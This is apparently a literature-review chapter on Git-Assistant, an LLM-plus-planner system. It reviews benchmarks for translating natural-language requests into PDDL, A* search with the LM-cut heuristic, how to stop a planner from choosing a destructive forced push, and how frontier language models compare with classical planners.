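Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, tested how well GPT-3.5 turns requests into formal goals, using stacks of blocks and household tasks. They concluded that the model was much better at translating goals than at planning. It could use general knowledge to fill in missing details, such as turning "Set a table for two" into a goal with two cups, plates and sets of utensils. But it did poorly at counting and spatial reasoning, even with simple commands such as putting a pen into the box that has three books. Git requests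 can also require counting, as when someone wants to squash every commit since Tuesday.

More recent models do better. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, compared six models from 2025 on 90 goals. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, wrote the goals in ordinary English, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and could not see the domain files. Four of the eight domains were modelled on video games, because the company wants game testers to be able to state goals for a planner. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the correct answer for those was to say so.

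| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal when none was possible | Refused a possible goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

Only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. The most common mistake was writing a goal for something the domain could not express. In Git-Assistant, this could happen if Alice asked to restore one file to last week's version, because the action model doesn't cover restoring single files. The language model should report this, but it might instead pick the nearest goal that the domain can express, such as rolling the whole branch back to last week's commit.

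Balyo and colleagues reduced such mistakes by listing in the prompt the reasons a goal might be inexpressible. Asking for short, simple goals also made the answers more accurate. They also removed the initial state from the prompt, leaving only a list of objects, because accuracy fell when the problem file was long. That works if the request names everything it refers to, but a model without the initial state can't identify "my current branch". Git-Assistant has to include the state, so its prompts grow with the repository.

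These results support the argument, but the study didn't test the same models on planning. It therefore shows that naming goals is fairly easy for them, but not that it is easier than planning. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at the other, since Git-Assistant became much less accurate when its developers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained for multi-step reasoning.

### When the model has to write the whole problem

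Many systems have the model write more than the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 145,918 English descriptions, each paired with a correct PDDL problem file. The model gets the domain file and must write the objects, the initial state and the goal. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls with grippers and painting floor tiles.

Earlier studies usually counted a translation as correct if a planner could solve it. Zuo and colleagues objected that a model can write a solvable problem unrelated to the request. If the request is for a tower of three blocks and the model leaves out one fact, the planner will build a tower of two and report success.

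Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text doesn't work either. If there are only three blocks, a goal with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c* implies that *c* is on the table, whether or not the file says so. Planetarium's test first adds all such implied facts to both goals. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and the facts that connect them, and checks whether the two graphs are identical apart from the object names.

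When GPT-4o wrote the files without a worked example, 96.1 percent were parseable and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. A planner would therefore have solved the wrong problem for roughly 70 of every 100 files.

The low accuracy figures still cited for translating requests into PDDL are out of date. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck for the whole field, citing evidence that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations are semantically correct. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems each. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, produced semantically correct translations in 27 percent of cases without a worked example and 42 percent with one. GPT-5.5 scored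 93 and 98 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100 percent in both conditions. These scores include up to two rounds of repair, but the two stronger models needed almost none.

The survey's conclusion could still hold for real requests, where users don't list every object and its starting position. Rosa and colleagues point out that much of the text in these benchmarks is formal and already close to the structure of the PDDL file.

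Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, found a case where translating was less successful than planning. The task was to arrange a few software services, each with certain inputs and outputs, into a workflow. Kang generated 2,296 easy problems and gave them to nine open models. When the models planned directly, the best one produced a valid plan for about 85 percent of the problems that had a solution. Kang also asked the models to convert each problem description into JSON, a text format for structured data. The best model converted only 73 percent of the descriptions without error, and when it failed, it was mostly because it left out elements.

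The gap is smaller than it looks because the 85 percent leaves out unsolvable problems. With those included, the best model planned correctly 77 percent of the time. The translation task was also very different from Git-Assistant's, since the model had to copy out every service with its inputs and outputs, and it made more mistakes as the number of services grew. In Git-Assistant, that information is in the domain file, which the model never has to write. Kang argues that an unnecessary translation step can make results worse, which seems right when the step means recopying a long description.

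### Writing the domain as well

In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the model writes both the domain and the problem. The model gets a short English description and the names of the actions and their parameters, but no preconditions or effects. They collected 711 problems in 23 domains and tested on 106 problems from four of those domains, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a new domain in which a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs. They counted a plan as correct only if it worked in a simulator with the original rules, so a mistranslated problem could not pass just because it was solvable.

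The PDDLCoder system works like a coding agent. The model creates and edits the PDDL files, and it can run a syntax checker or a planner at any point, for up to 50 rounds. It can also call a plan reviewer, a second language model that reads the plan and the English description but not the PDDL. The table shows the results with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the model.

| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
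|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| Direct planning, reasoning in steps | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |
| Direct planning with self-correction | – | – | 32 | 74 (69.8%) |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 (68.9%) |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translator | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL, an earlier translator | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |

The two earlier translators, VML_PDDL and NL2Plan, did much worse than a model that wrote the plan directly. More than half of their failures were invalid files, which feedback from a parser can fix. VML_PDDL had no external syntax check. NL2Plan had several kinds of feedback but applied them in a fixed order, so it could not go back and correct an invalid action name.

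The plan reviewer accounts for much of PDDLCoder's lead. Without it, the system solved fewer problems than direct planning, although almost all of its PDDL files were still valid and solvable. In the ring domain, the model often failed to write the rule that a ring under another ring can't move. The planner produced plans that broke this rule, and nothing in the PDDL showed that they were wrong. The success rate in that domain was 93 percent with the reviewer and 40 percent without it.

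PDDLCoder also used about 70 times as much input text per problem as plain direct planning. That may not be worthwhile for small problems, but direct planning by step-by-step reasoning solved nothing with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. The results also depend heavily on the model. With Qwen 3.6 35B, PDDLCoder solved only 11 of the 106 problems. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences between methods mean little.

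Most of these failures came from parts of the PDDL that Git-Assistant's model doesn't write, so they aren't evidence against translating only the goal. They suggest having the language model write as little of the formal description as possible.

### Repair with parser and planner feedback

The commonest remedy for a faulty translation is to return it to the model with an error report. In the system that Rosa and colleagues built, each problem file has to pass a series of checks:

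1. A parser looks for faulty syntax.
2. A program compares the file with the domain and finds undeclared objects, unknown predicates and wrong types.
3. A planner tries to find a plan, and the validator VAL checks the result.
4. A language model acts as critic, comparing the file with the English description.

If a check fails, the model receives its previous file with a list of the errors and tries again, up to three attempts in total. Only the critic can detect a well-formed problem that doesn't match the meaning of the request, and it was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. In the other 11, the critic had rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three unfaithful ones.

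The repair loop therefore helped more with passing the checks than with getting the meaning right. On the Planetarium problems, it raised the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that passed all the checks from 33 to 50 percent, and the share with the right meaning from 18 to 27 percent. On problems from three other domains, Rosa and colleagues found that repair lowered the share of files that exactly matched the reference from 67 to 57 percent, so some repairs changed files that had been right.

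Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used similar feedback in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, has about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains, and the model again writes the problem file for a given domain. Before any training, the small Llama 3.1-8B wrote parseable files 76 percent of the time, but the planner could solve only 10 percent of those. Fine-tuning on examples from the benchmark raised the two figures to 86 and 80 percent. Up to five rounds of planner feedback then added less than one percentage point to the solvable share.

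The fine-tuned model with feedback and a planner solved 78 percent of a set of delivery problems. Six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, planned directly, and the best of them solved 57 percent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because their model had a planner to do the search. Their model had also trained on problems from the same domain.

One of their examples shows how a repair works and how it can go wrong. In a delivery problem, the model declares the package, the truck and both locations but omits the road between them. The file parses, but no plan exists because the truck can't move. Using the planner's report, the model finds and adds the missing road, which makes the problem solvable. This corrects a mistake if the description mentions the road. Otherwise the model has invented it, and the planner's feedback wouldn't reveal this because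 it only measures whether a plan exists.

Git-Assistant's design rules out that kind of invention because the model can't change the initial state. If someone added a repair loop, the model could only change the goal, and the easiest way to make an impossible goal achievable is to drop part of it.

### Building the problem through tool calls

Saraiva and Kirste (2026), in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, tried to prevent faulty files instead of repairing them. In their system, the model makes tool calls such as "declare object", "declare initial condition", "declare goal" and "undo", and never writes PDDL itself. A planning library keeps the problem description. The library checks each addition against the domain and rejects it if, for example, it refers to an undeclared object or has the wrong number of arguments. After each accepted change,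 the model sees the updated problem.

They compared this with having the model write a complete PDDL file, using 2,550 problems from three standard domains. Qwen 3.5 122B got 0.24 percent of the problems wrong with tool calls and 7.06 percent when it wrote the file. GPT-OSS 120B got 0.59 and 5.53 percent wrong. Accuracy with tool calls held steady as the problems grew to more than 350 declarations, while the accuracy of written files depended on their size.

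The improvement probably comes more from the structured format and the library's checks than from building the problem in small steps. Runs that used a tool for declaring an entire problem at once were correct in 1,590 of 1,598 cases. The system also asked the model to review its work before calling the planner, but this corrected a wrong problem in only 2.7 percent of runs.

Applied to Git, such a library would reject a goal about "feature1" if the branch is called feature_1, but accept one about feature_2, because that branch exists. The descriptions in the test were also mostly templated, with every fact spelled out, so the error rates would be higher on requests as brief as Alice's.

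### A simpler output format

GenPlanX, an office assistant from the same research group as Git-Assistant, uses a different method to avoid having the model write PDDL. In *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution*, Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues (2025) have the model return a Python dictionary (a list of named entries), which they consider easier for a model to write than PDDL. An ordinary program then compiles the dictionary into a PDDL problem file.

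The dictionary can also hold information that PDDL can't. In one example, the user wants a bar chart of yearly balances on a slide, saved as graph.pptx. The dictionary records the presentation file's type and path. The planner needs only the fact that the file exists. When the plan runs, the code for each action looks up the path in the dictionary. Git-Assistant's mapping does the same for branch names and files, but in GenPlanX the model also writes the initial state.

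A compiler can guarantee balanced brackets and a correct file structure, but it can't check whether the contents match the request. In another of the paper's examples, the user gives the cost of reading from the second of two databases as 3, but the formal problem has 2. This may be an editing slip in the paper, and the lowest-cost plan is the same either way, but no format check would have found it. Borrajo and colleagues give worked examples but don't measure how often the system's translations are right.

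### Reading the goal back to the user

Only the user knows what the request meant, so the most direct check is to show them the goal before planning. Xie and colleagues noted in 2023 that a PDDL goal is readable enough to inspect before it goes to a planner, but only someone who knows the notation can do this. Rosa and colleagues leave explaining the formal problem to the user for future work.

Some evidence suggests that involving the user helps. Dantas and colleagues report that translation into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, was 86 percent accurate when users could clear up ambiguities interactively and 44 percent accurate when they could not.

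Git-Assistant could show Alice the English interpretation that its model writes before the goal facts, but that interpretation can be right when the facts are wrong. If the model understands that Alice wants master merged into feature_1 but writes the two names in the wrong order, she will read a correct sentence and approve the wrong goal. It would be safer to have ordinary code generate the English from the goal facts, with one fixed sentence for each predicate. Alice would then read "feature_1 will be merged into master" and could stop the merge.

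Even then, a missing goal is harder to notice than a wrong one. If the model omits the requirement that Alice's uncommitted edits stay in her files, every sentence she reads will still be correct. She is more likely to spot the problem in the plan, which will contain a `git stash` without a `git stash pop`.

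## Searching for the command sequence

Once the planner has a goal, it can search for the commands. Git-Assistant uses Fast Downward for this, as LLM+P did. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, describes it as a forward planner, which starts from the present state and works towards the goal.

### Forward search

A forward planner starts by expanding the initial state, which means finding every action whose preconditions hold there and computing the state each would lead to. It then expands the new states until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. The planner runs no Git commands during the search.

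In the toy model, Alice starts on feature_2 with uncommitted changes, and feature_1 is behind. She can either stash her changes or commit them to feature_2. Committing leads to a dead end, a state from which no plan exists, because the toy model has no action that moves a commit to another branch.

The search is difficult because there are so many states. With two branches, the toy model has ten facts, each true or false, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each additional branch adds four facts and multiplies the total by 16, so ten branches give about 4.4 trillion.

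Most of these combinations are impossible, since Alice can't be on two branches at once. Fast Downward exploits this by first translating the PDDL into variables that can take several values. Alice's problem needs only three:

- the current branch (two values);
- whether feature_1 is behind (two values);
- where her edits are, which could be in her files, in the stash, or committed or published on either branch (six values).

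That leaves 24 combinations, and she can reach 22 of them. But each further branch that is behind can be pulled or left alone, which at least doubles the number of reachable states, so twenty such branches would multiply it by more than a million. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, note that planning is PSPACE-complete. In practice, this means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

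### A* and the LM-cut estimate

A planner that tried all one-action sequences, then all two-action sequences and so on would find a shortest plan, but it would spend much of its time moving away from the goal. A*, a search method from 1968, gives each state *s* a score:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g* is the cost of the lowest-cost known path from the initial state to *s*, and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* always expands the state with the lowest score. If every action costs 1, a plan's cost is its number of actions.

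The estimate *h* is a heuristic. If it never exceeds the true remaining cost, it is admissible, and A* always returns a lowest-cost plan. Suppose A* were about to return a plan with a cost of 14 when another had a cost of 6. Some state on the lower-cost plan would still be waiting for expansion. Its score would be at most 6, because *h* doesn't overestimate the cost of the rest of that plan, so A* would expand it first. If *h* were 20 for that state, A* could return the worse plan.

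An estimate of zero for every state is admissible but doesn't guide the search. *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions* (Helmert and Domshlak, 2009) introduced a much better estimate, the landmark-cut (LM-cut) heuristic. It works on a simplified problem in which no action makes a fact false. Conditions such as "no uncommitted changes" also count as facts, so after a stash in the simplified problem, Alice's files are both clean and edited. She can switch branches and commit without restoring the stash, so five actions solve the simplified problem: stash, checkout, pull, commit and push.

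Even in the simplified problem, finding the cheapest plan can take too long, so LM-cut calculates a lower limit on its cost:

1. Find a set of actions, called a landmark, such that every plan for the simplified problem must use at least one of them.
2. Add the cost of the cheapest action in the set to the estimate.
3. Subtract that amount from the cost of every action in the set, so that the same cost never counts twice.
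4. Repeat until the remaining costs no longer force the estimate up.

For Alice, this produces five sets. Four contain a single action each: push, commit to feature_1, pull, and checkout of feature_1. The fifth contains both stash and commit to feature_2, because either would leave her files clean. Each set adds 1, so the estimate is 5. The true cost is 6.

Helmert and Domshlak explain in *LM-Cut* (2011) that the set of all actions with a cost is always a landmark, but using it lowers every cost at once, so Alice's estimate would stop at 1. LM-cut looks for small sets by linking each effect to the highest-cost precondition of the action that produces it, and then cutting these chains near the goal.

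A better estimate takes longer to compute. Helmert and Domshlak found that, on one block-stacking problem with a 30-step solution, A* expanded 3.8 million states with a simpler admissible heuristic and 13,162 with LM-cut. LM-cut reduced the number of expanded states by a factor of about 290, but made the search only six times faster.

LM-cut is no longer the strongest choice. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) tested several planners on 1,170 tasks, allowing 300 seconds per task. A* with LM-cut solved 209, and the recommended version of a newer planner, Scorpion, solved 272. Their own system solved 348, using heuristics that a language model wrote for each domain.

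Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues use A* with the LM-cut heuristic and stop the planner after 60 seconds. They set this limit to allow a meaningful comparison with a language model that answers in seconds, though they accept that some requests may need longer. In their basic tests, planning added about 15 seconds on average.

### Alice's problem, step by step

The table follows A* with LM-cut along the plan it finds for the toy problem, where the goal is `(published feature_1)`.

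| Action just taken | *g* | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial state) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| stash | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| checkout feature_1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| pull feature_1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| pop | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| commit to feature_1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| push feature_1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The score rises after the first action because the edits really have left Alice's files, so the estimate now includes restoring them.

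The preconditions allow no other order for these six actions. Stash, checkout and pull have to come in that order, as in the three-action version. Pull requires clean files, so Alice has to pull before she restores her edits with pop. Commit requires edits to record, so it follows pop, and push requires an unpushed commit, so it comes last. The plan includes a pull only because push requires that the branch not be behind.

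A* immediately rules out the commit to feature_2 because LM-cut gives the resulting state an infinite estimate. The only other possible detour comes after checkout, where Alice could restore her edits before pulling. That state also scores 6, because in the simplified problem she could commit and still pull afterwards. A* therefore expands six or seven of the 22 states before it reaches the goal.

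The *h* column also illustrates how Pereira and colleagues prove that a heuristic is admissible. They require that it be zero at every goal state and that no action lower it by more than the action's cost. Any plan that reaches a goal therefore brings the estimate down to zero, and the total drop is at most the plan's cost, so the starting estimate can't exceed that cost.

### A shortest plan that destroys work

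Now add a forced push to the toy model, which Git-Assistant's action model also has.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| force-push b | on b; unpushed b | not unpushed b; not behind b; published b |

Unlike an ordinary push, a force-push doesn't require the branch to be up to date. Alice no longer needs to pull, and the shortest plan has five actions: stash, checkout, pop, commit and force-push. The force-push replaces the server's copy of feature_1 with hers and removes the commits her colleagues pushed since she last updated.

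The plan is valid because every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end. It is also optimal because no valid plan is shorter. No fact in the model represents the lost commits, so the plan ends in exactly the same modeled state as the safe plan: Alice is on feature_1, her files are clean, and the branch is published and not behind.

Git-Assistant's prompt recommends adding a goal that a branch be up to date if it is behind. Adding this goal for feature_1 would not help in the toy model, because her copy is up to date after the forced push: the server no longer has anything she lacks. In Git-Assistant itself, the result would depend on the preconditions of its forced push and on which actions can make a branch count as updated.

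Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues say their planner's output is guaranteed to be valid and optimal. They also conclude that developers can trust that the proposed commands are safe to apply, because none of the system's failures came from a Git command that went wrong. Neither point establishes safety, since Git would run all five of these commands without an error.

### Three ways to repair the model

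The simplest change is a stricter precondition that allows a forced push only when b is not behind. Alice then has to pull first, and the shortest plan has six actions again. The plan may still end in a forced push, but it would have the same effect as an ordinary push because there is nothing on the server to overwrite.

But this also blocks the legitimate use. If Alice squashes three commits that she has already pushed, the server still has the three originals, which her copy lacks. In the toy model, her branch is now behind, so the new rule forbids the only push that would work. A better precondition would distinguish the commits she replaced from other people's commits, which requires another fact and code to compute it.

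**A forbidden fact.** The model can instead record the damage. A new effect, `(when (behind ?b) (overwritten ?b))`, marks a branch as overwritten if someone force-pushes it while it is behind. The goal becomes:

```
(and (published feature_1)
     (not (overwritten feature_1)))
```

A goal applies only to the final state, but no action can make `overwritten` false again, so a plan that overwrites the branch at any point fails. Alice's edits, by contrast, may leave her files temporarily as long as they come back, so an ordinary goal about the final state is enough.

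Because the prohibition is part of the goal, the system can lift it for a single request, such as when Alice has squashed her own commits and confirms that she wants to replace the originals. Every other goal must include it, and a language model may leave it out, so it would be better for ordinary code to add it after the model has finished.

If a forced push costs 10 and everything else still costs 1, the unsafe plan costs 4 + 10 = 14 and the safe one costs 6, so A* returns the safe one. Any forced-push cost above 2 would give the same result, and at exactly 2 the plans would tie.

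A cost discourages the forced push but doesn't forbid it, so the planner will still choose it if the alternatives have a higher total cost. For example, it would choose the unsafe plan over a safe one with fifteen actions. The difference between discouraging and forbidding is clearest if Alice has already committed her edits to feature_1 without pulling, so that her branch and the server's have diverged. The toy model has no action for combining them.

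| Repair | Alice's original request | Branch already diverged |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overwrites colleagues' commits | Overwrites colleagues' commits |
| Stricter precondition | Safe plan, six actions | No plan |
| Forbidden fact | Safe plan, six actions | No plan |
| Cost of 10 | Safe plan, six actions | Overwrites colleagues' commits |

"No plan" is the better answer in the last column, because Alice can then ask for help. Costs are more useful for choosing between acceptable plans, for example so that the planner chooses an ordinary push when both kinds would be harmless.

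All three repairs require someone to have anticipated the danger, and the first two also require `behind` to be correct. If a colleague has pushed since the last fetch, the planner may treat a forced push as harmless. Git would then reject an ordinary push, but the force option disables that check.

### What the planner guarantees

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no better plan exists, and any problem it reports as unsolvable is unsolvable. Given enough time and memory, A* with LM-cut is sound, complete and optimal, but only relative to the action model, initial state and goal in the PDDL files. Pereira and colleagues, whose planner has machine-checked proofs, warn that an inaccurate model can still yield plans that are unsafe in the real system. Their checks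 also found a mistake in a problem from a 2023 planning competition. The problem listed a floor tile as clear when a robot was standing on it, so a valid plan could move a second robot onto the same tile.

The planner's code can also contain bugs. A validator such as VAL can easily check one plan by stepping through it. The other two guarantees concern all the plans the planner did not return, so they need a different kind of evidence.

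Dold and colleagues have the planner produce a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate describes a property that is true at the start, that no action can make false, and that is false in every goal state. If such a property exists, no plan can reach the goal. For Alice's diverged branch under the stricter precondition, the property is that feature_1 is behind, has unpushed commits and is not published. The preconditions of pull and both kinds of push fail in that state, and no other action changes any of the three facts. To prove that a plan is optimal, the certificate adds the cost so far to the property and shows that no goal state can be reached at a lower cost than the plan's.

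### No plan, or not enough time

A planner can fail to return a plan because none exists or because it ran out of time. Alice learns something about her request only in the first case, because after a timeout there may still be a plan that the planner would have found in another ten seconds.

Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists separate codes for a problem that is provably unsolvable (11), a search that ended without a solution (12), and a search that ran out of memory (22) or time (23). Code 12 is needed because some heuristics wrongly label states as dead ends, and a search that discards those states can end without having ruled out every plan. LM-cut gives an infinite estimate only to real dead ends, so when A* with LM-cut has no states left to expand, no plan exists.

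The planner has not always reported this clearly. According to the same list, hill-climbing is the only search method that uses code 11. In February 2026 the developers prepared a change that lets A* with LM-cut use it too, according to Fast Downward's *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* (2026). They had also noticed that some searches printed a message saying they had completely explored the state space when they might not have.

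Git-Assistant's prompt relies on this distinction. If a request is impossible or bad practice, the prompt allows the language model to return an empty goal, but the preferred option is to leave the matter to the planner, so that the problem would be unsolvable "as a proof". A timeout after 60 seconds doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable. Bad practice is also often possible, as the forced push shows, and the planner will reject it only if the action model or the goal rules it out. Even a real proof applies only to the model. In the toy model, Alice provably can't publish her diverged branch without forcing it, although she can in real Git.

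### Giving up optimality for speed

Many planners, called satisficing planners, accept any valid plan rather than searching for an optimal one, so they can often solve much larger problems. Fast Downward began as a satisficing planner and won the non-optimising track of the 2004 planning competition.

A common method is greedy best-first search, which Gestrin and Seipp used in their experiments. It always expands the state with the lowest *h*, regardless of the path that led there. The heuristic doesn't have to be admissible, so designers can optimize it for search speed. Gestrin and Seipp had language models repeatedly revise C++ heuristics, for about $16 to $33 per run. On eight domains that they had not used for development, the best resulting heuristic solved more problems than any hand-designed heuristic they tested. A poor heuristic can slow the search or lengthen its plans, but it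 can't make a plan invalid, because the search still checks every precondition.

For Git, this faster search could produce needless commands, such as switching to a branch and back again. It could also undo one of the safety repairs. Suppose a forced push has a cost of 10, but the planner uses greedy search with an estimate that counts the remaining actions and ignores their costs. After checkout, restoring the stash leaves two actions, commit and force-push, while pulling leaves three. The search therefore restores the stash, and the planner returns the plan with the forced push, which has a total cost of 14. The stricter precondition and the forbidden fact would still work, because they make the unsafe plan invalid rather than just raising its cost.

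## How well language models plan without a planner

LLM+P and Git-Assistant both assume that a language model can't reliably find the steps by itself. This was reasonable in 2023, but the best model in recent tests solves about as many standard planning problems as the best planners do. This removes one reason for using a planner, but other reasons remain.

### The early evidence

Much of the early evidence came from PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Models write plans for problems such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and a validator checks whether each plan works. The problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps in the block-stacking set, but models at the time often wrote plausible plans that failed the check, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects.

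In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) used the PlanBench framework to measure how many actions in language models' plans could be executed before one failed. The average was 2.65, while plans from a conventional planner averaged 8.4 actions. Only 21.9 percent of the models' plans were valid.

Results vary widely around these averages. On block stacking, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote valid plans for 10 percent of the problems, and four small open models managed 3 percent or less. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, managed 79 and 94 percent. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward across a wider range of domains and found lower results. The best two models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, each solved 63.4 percent of the problems. The models did worst when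 a plan had to coordinate limited resources.

### Language models against the best planners

The strongest evidence that models can now plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since extended to newer models. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems for each, because models might have seen the competition's own problems in training. The new problems cover the same range of sizes as the originals, with up to 477 blocks to rearrange or plans of more than 1,000 steps.

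Each model received the PDDL domain and problem files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan. Any valid plan counted, however long. The three planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model and planner solved, first with the original names and then with the names replaced by random strings.

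| Model or planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best model and the best planner have very different strengths, as the results for each domain show.

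| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Painting floor tiles | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Carrying lift passengers | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
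| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Delivering packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Gemini's overall lead of 11 problems comes from the sandwich and spanner domains, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. The lead is also too small to rank the two, because Gemini attempted each problem only once and chance can change its score by several problems in one domain. For example, Gemini solved four more delivery problems with random names than with the original ones, although the random names are very unlikely to have helped.

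None of the studies in this section tested a model released since September 2026, so the current best models may well do better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models in this test only had to do the planner's job, because the files they were given listed every precondition and effect and the complete initial state. The equivalent for Git would be to give a language model Git-Assistant's PDDL files and ask it for the plan. A good enough language model would make the planner unnecessary, but someone would still have to write the action model, and ordinary code would still have to read the repository.

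A language model has one possible advantage over a planner, which is that its training data may cover risks the domain file omits. If the file doesn't say that a forced push can overwrite colleagues' commits, a planner can't account for that risk. A language model trained on many warnings about forced pushes might avoid one anyway, but it might also follow the file, and nobody can tell in advance which it will do.

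### What happens when the names mean nothing

A planner treats names as arbitrary labels. If someone renames `pull` to `xq7` and `dirty` to `zb2` throughout Alice's files, A* still finds a plan with the same six actions. A language model can also use what it learned during training about pulling, so random names test how well it plans from the rules alone.

Every language model that could solve the original problems did worse when the names in them were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6 percent fewer problems, GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer. GPT-4.1 solved none, down from 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

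The drop shows that the models use what the names mean. Gemini still solved 231 problems without meaningful names, so the drop doesn't show that the models only recall familiar plans. But this result doesn't prove that Gemini reasoned from the rules alone, because Corrêa and colleagues found from its reasoning that it often recognised a domain from its structure, for example by working out that a grid with movable objects was Sokoban. It did this consistently in the block, tile, Sokoban and delivery domains, and never in the other four. Its score fell by seven problems in both groups, however, so recognising a domain doesn't seem to explain how it did so well.

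Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names by giving an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 block-stacking problems five times, with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the names replaced. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. The names must have caused the drop, because the shortest plan for each problem stayed the same length and the model never refused to answer. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only 40 problems.

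This weakness matters little for Git, whose commands have familiar names. It could matter more for a company's in-house tools, especially those with obscure or misleading names.

### Giving the model a planner

If a model already plans well, adding a planner should help it less. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models working alone with a system in which the same model writes both PDDL files from an English description and a planner then looks for a plan. The model has up to four rounds to write and repair the files. The table shows the percentage of PlanBench problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

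| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Deliveries | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocks, disguised names | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Deliveries, disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Adding a planner helped GPT-5.4 a great deal but Gemini 3 Flash hardly at all, since Gemini already solved nearly everything. GPT-5.4's low scores without a planner probably understate what it can do. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 76.6 percent alone on these sets, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28 percent. GPT-5.4 may have done little reasoning before it answered, in which case more reasoning might have closed much of the gap without a planner.

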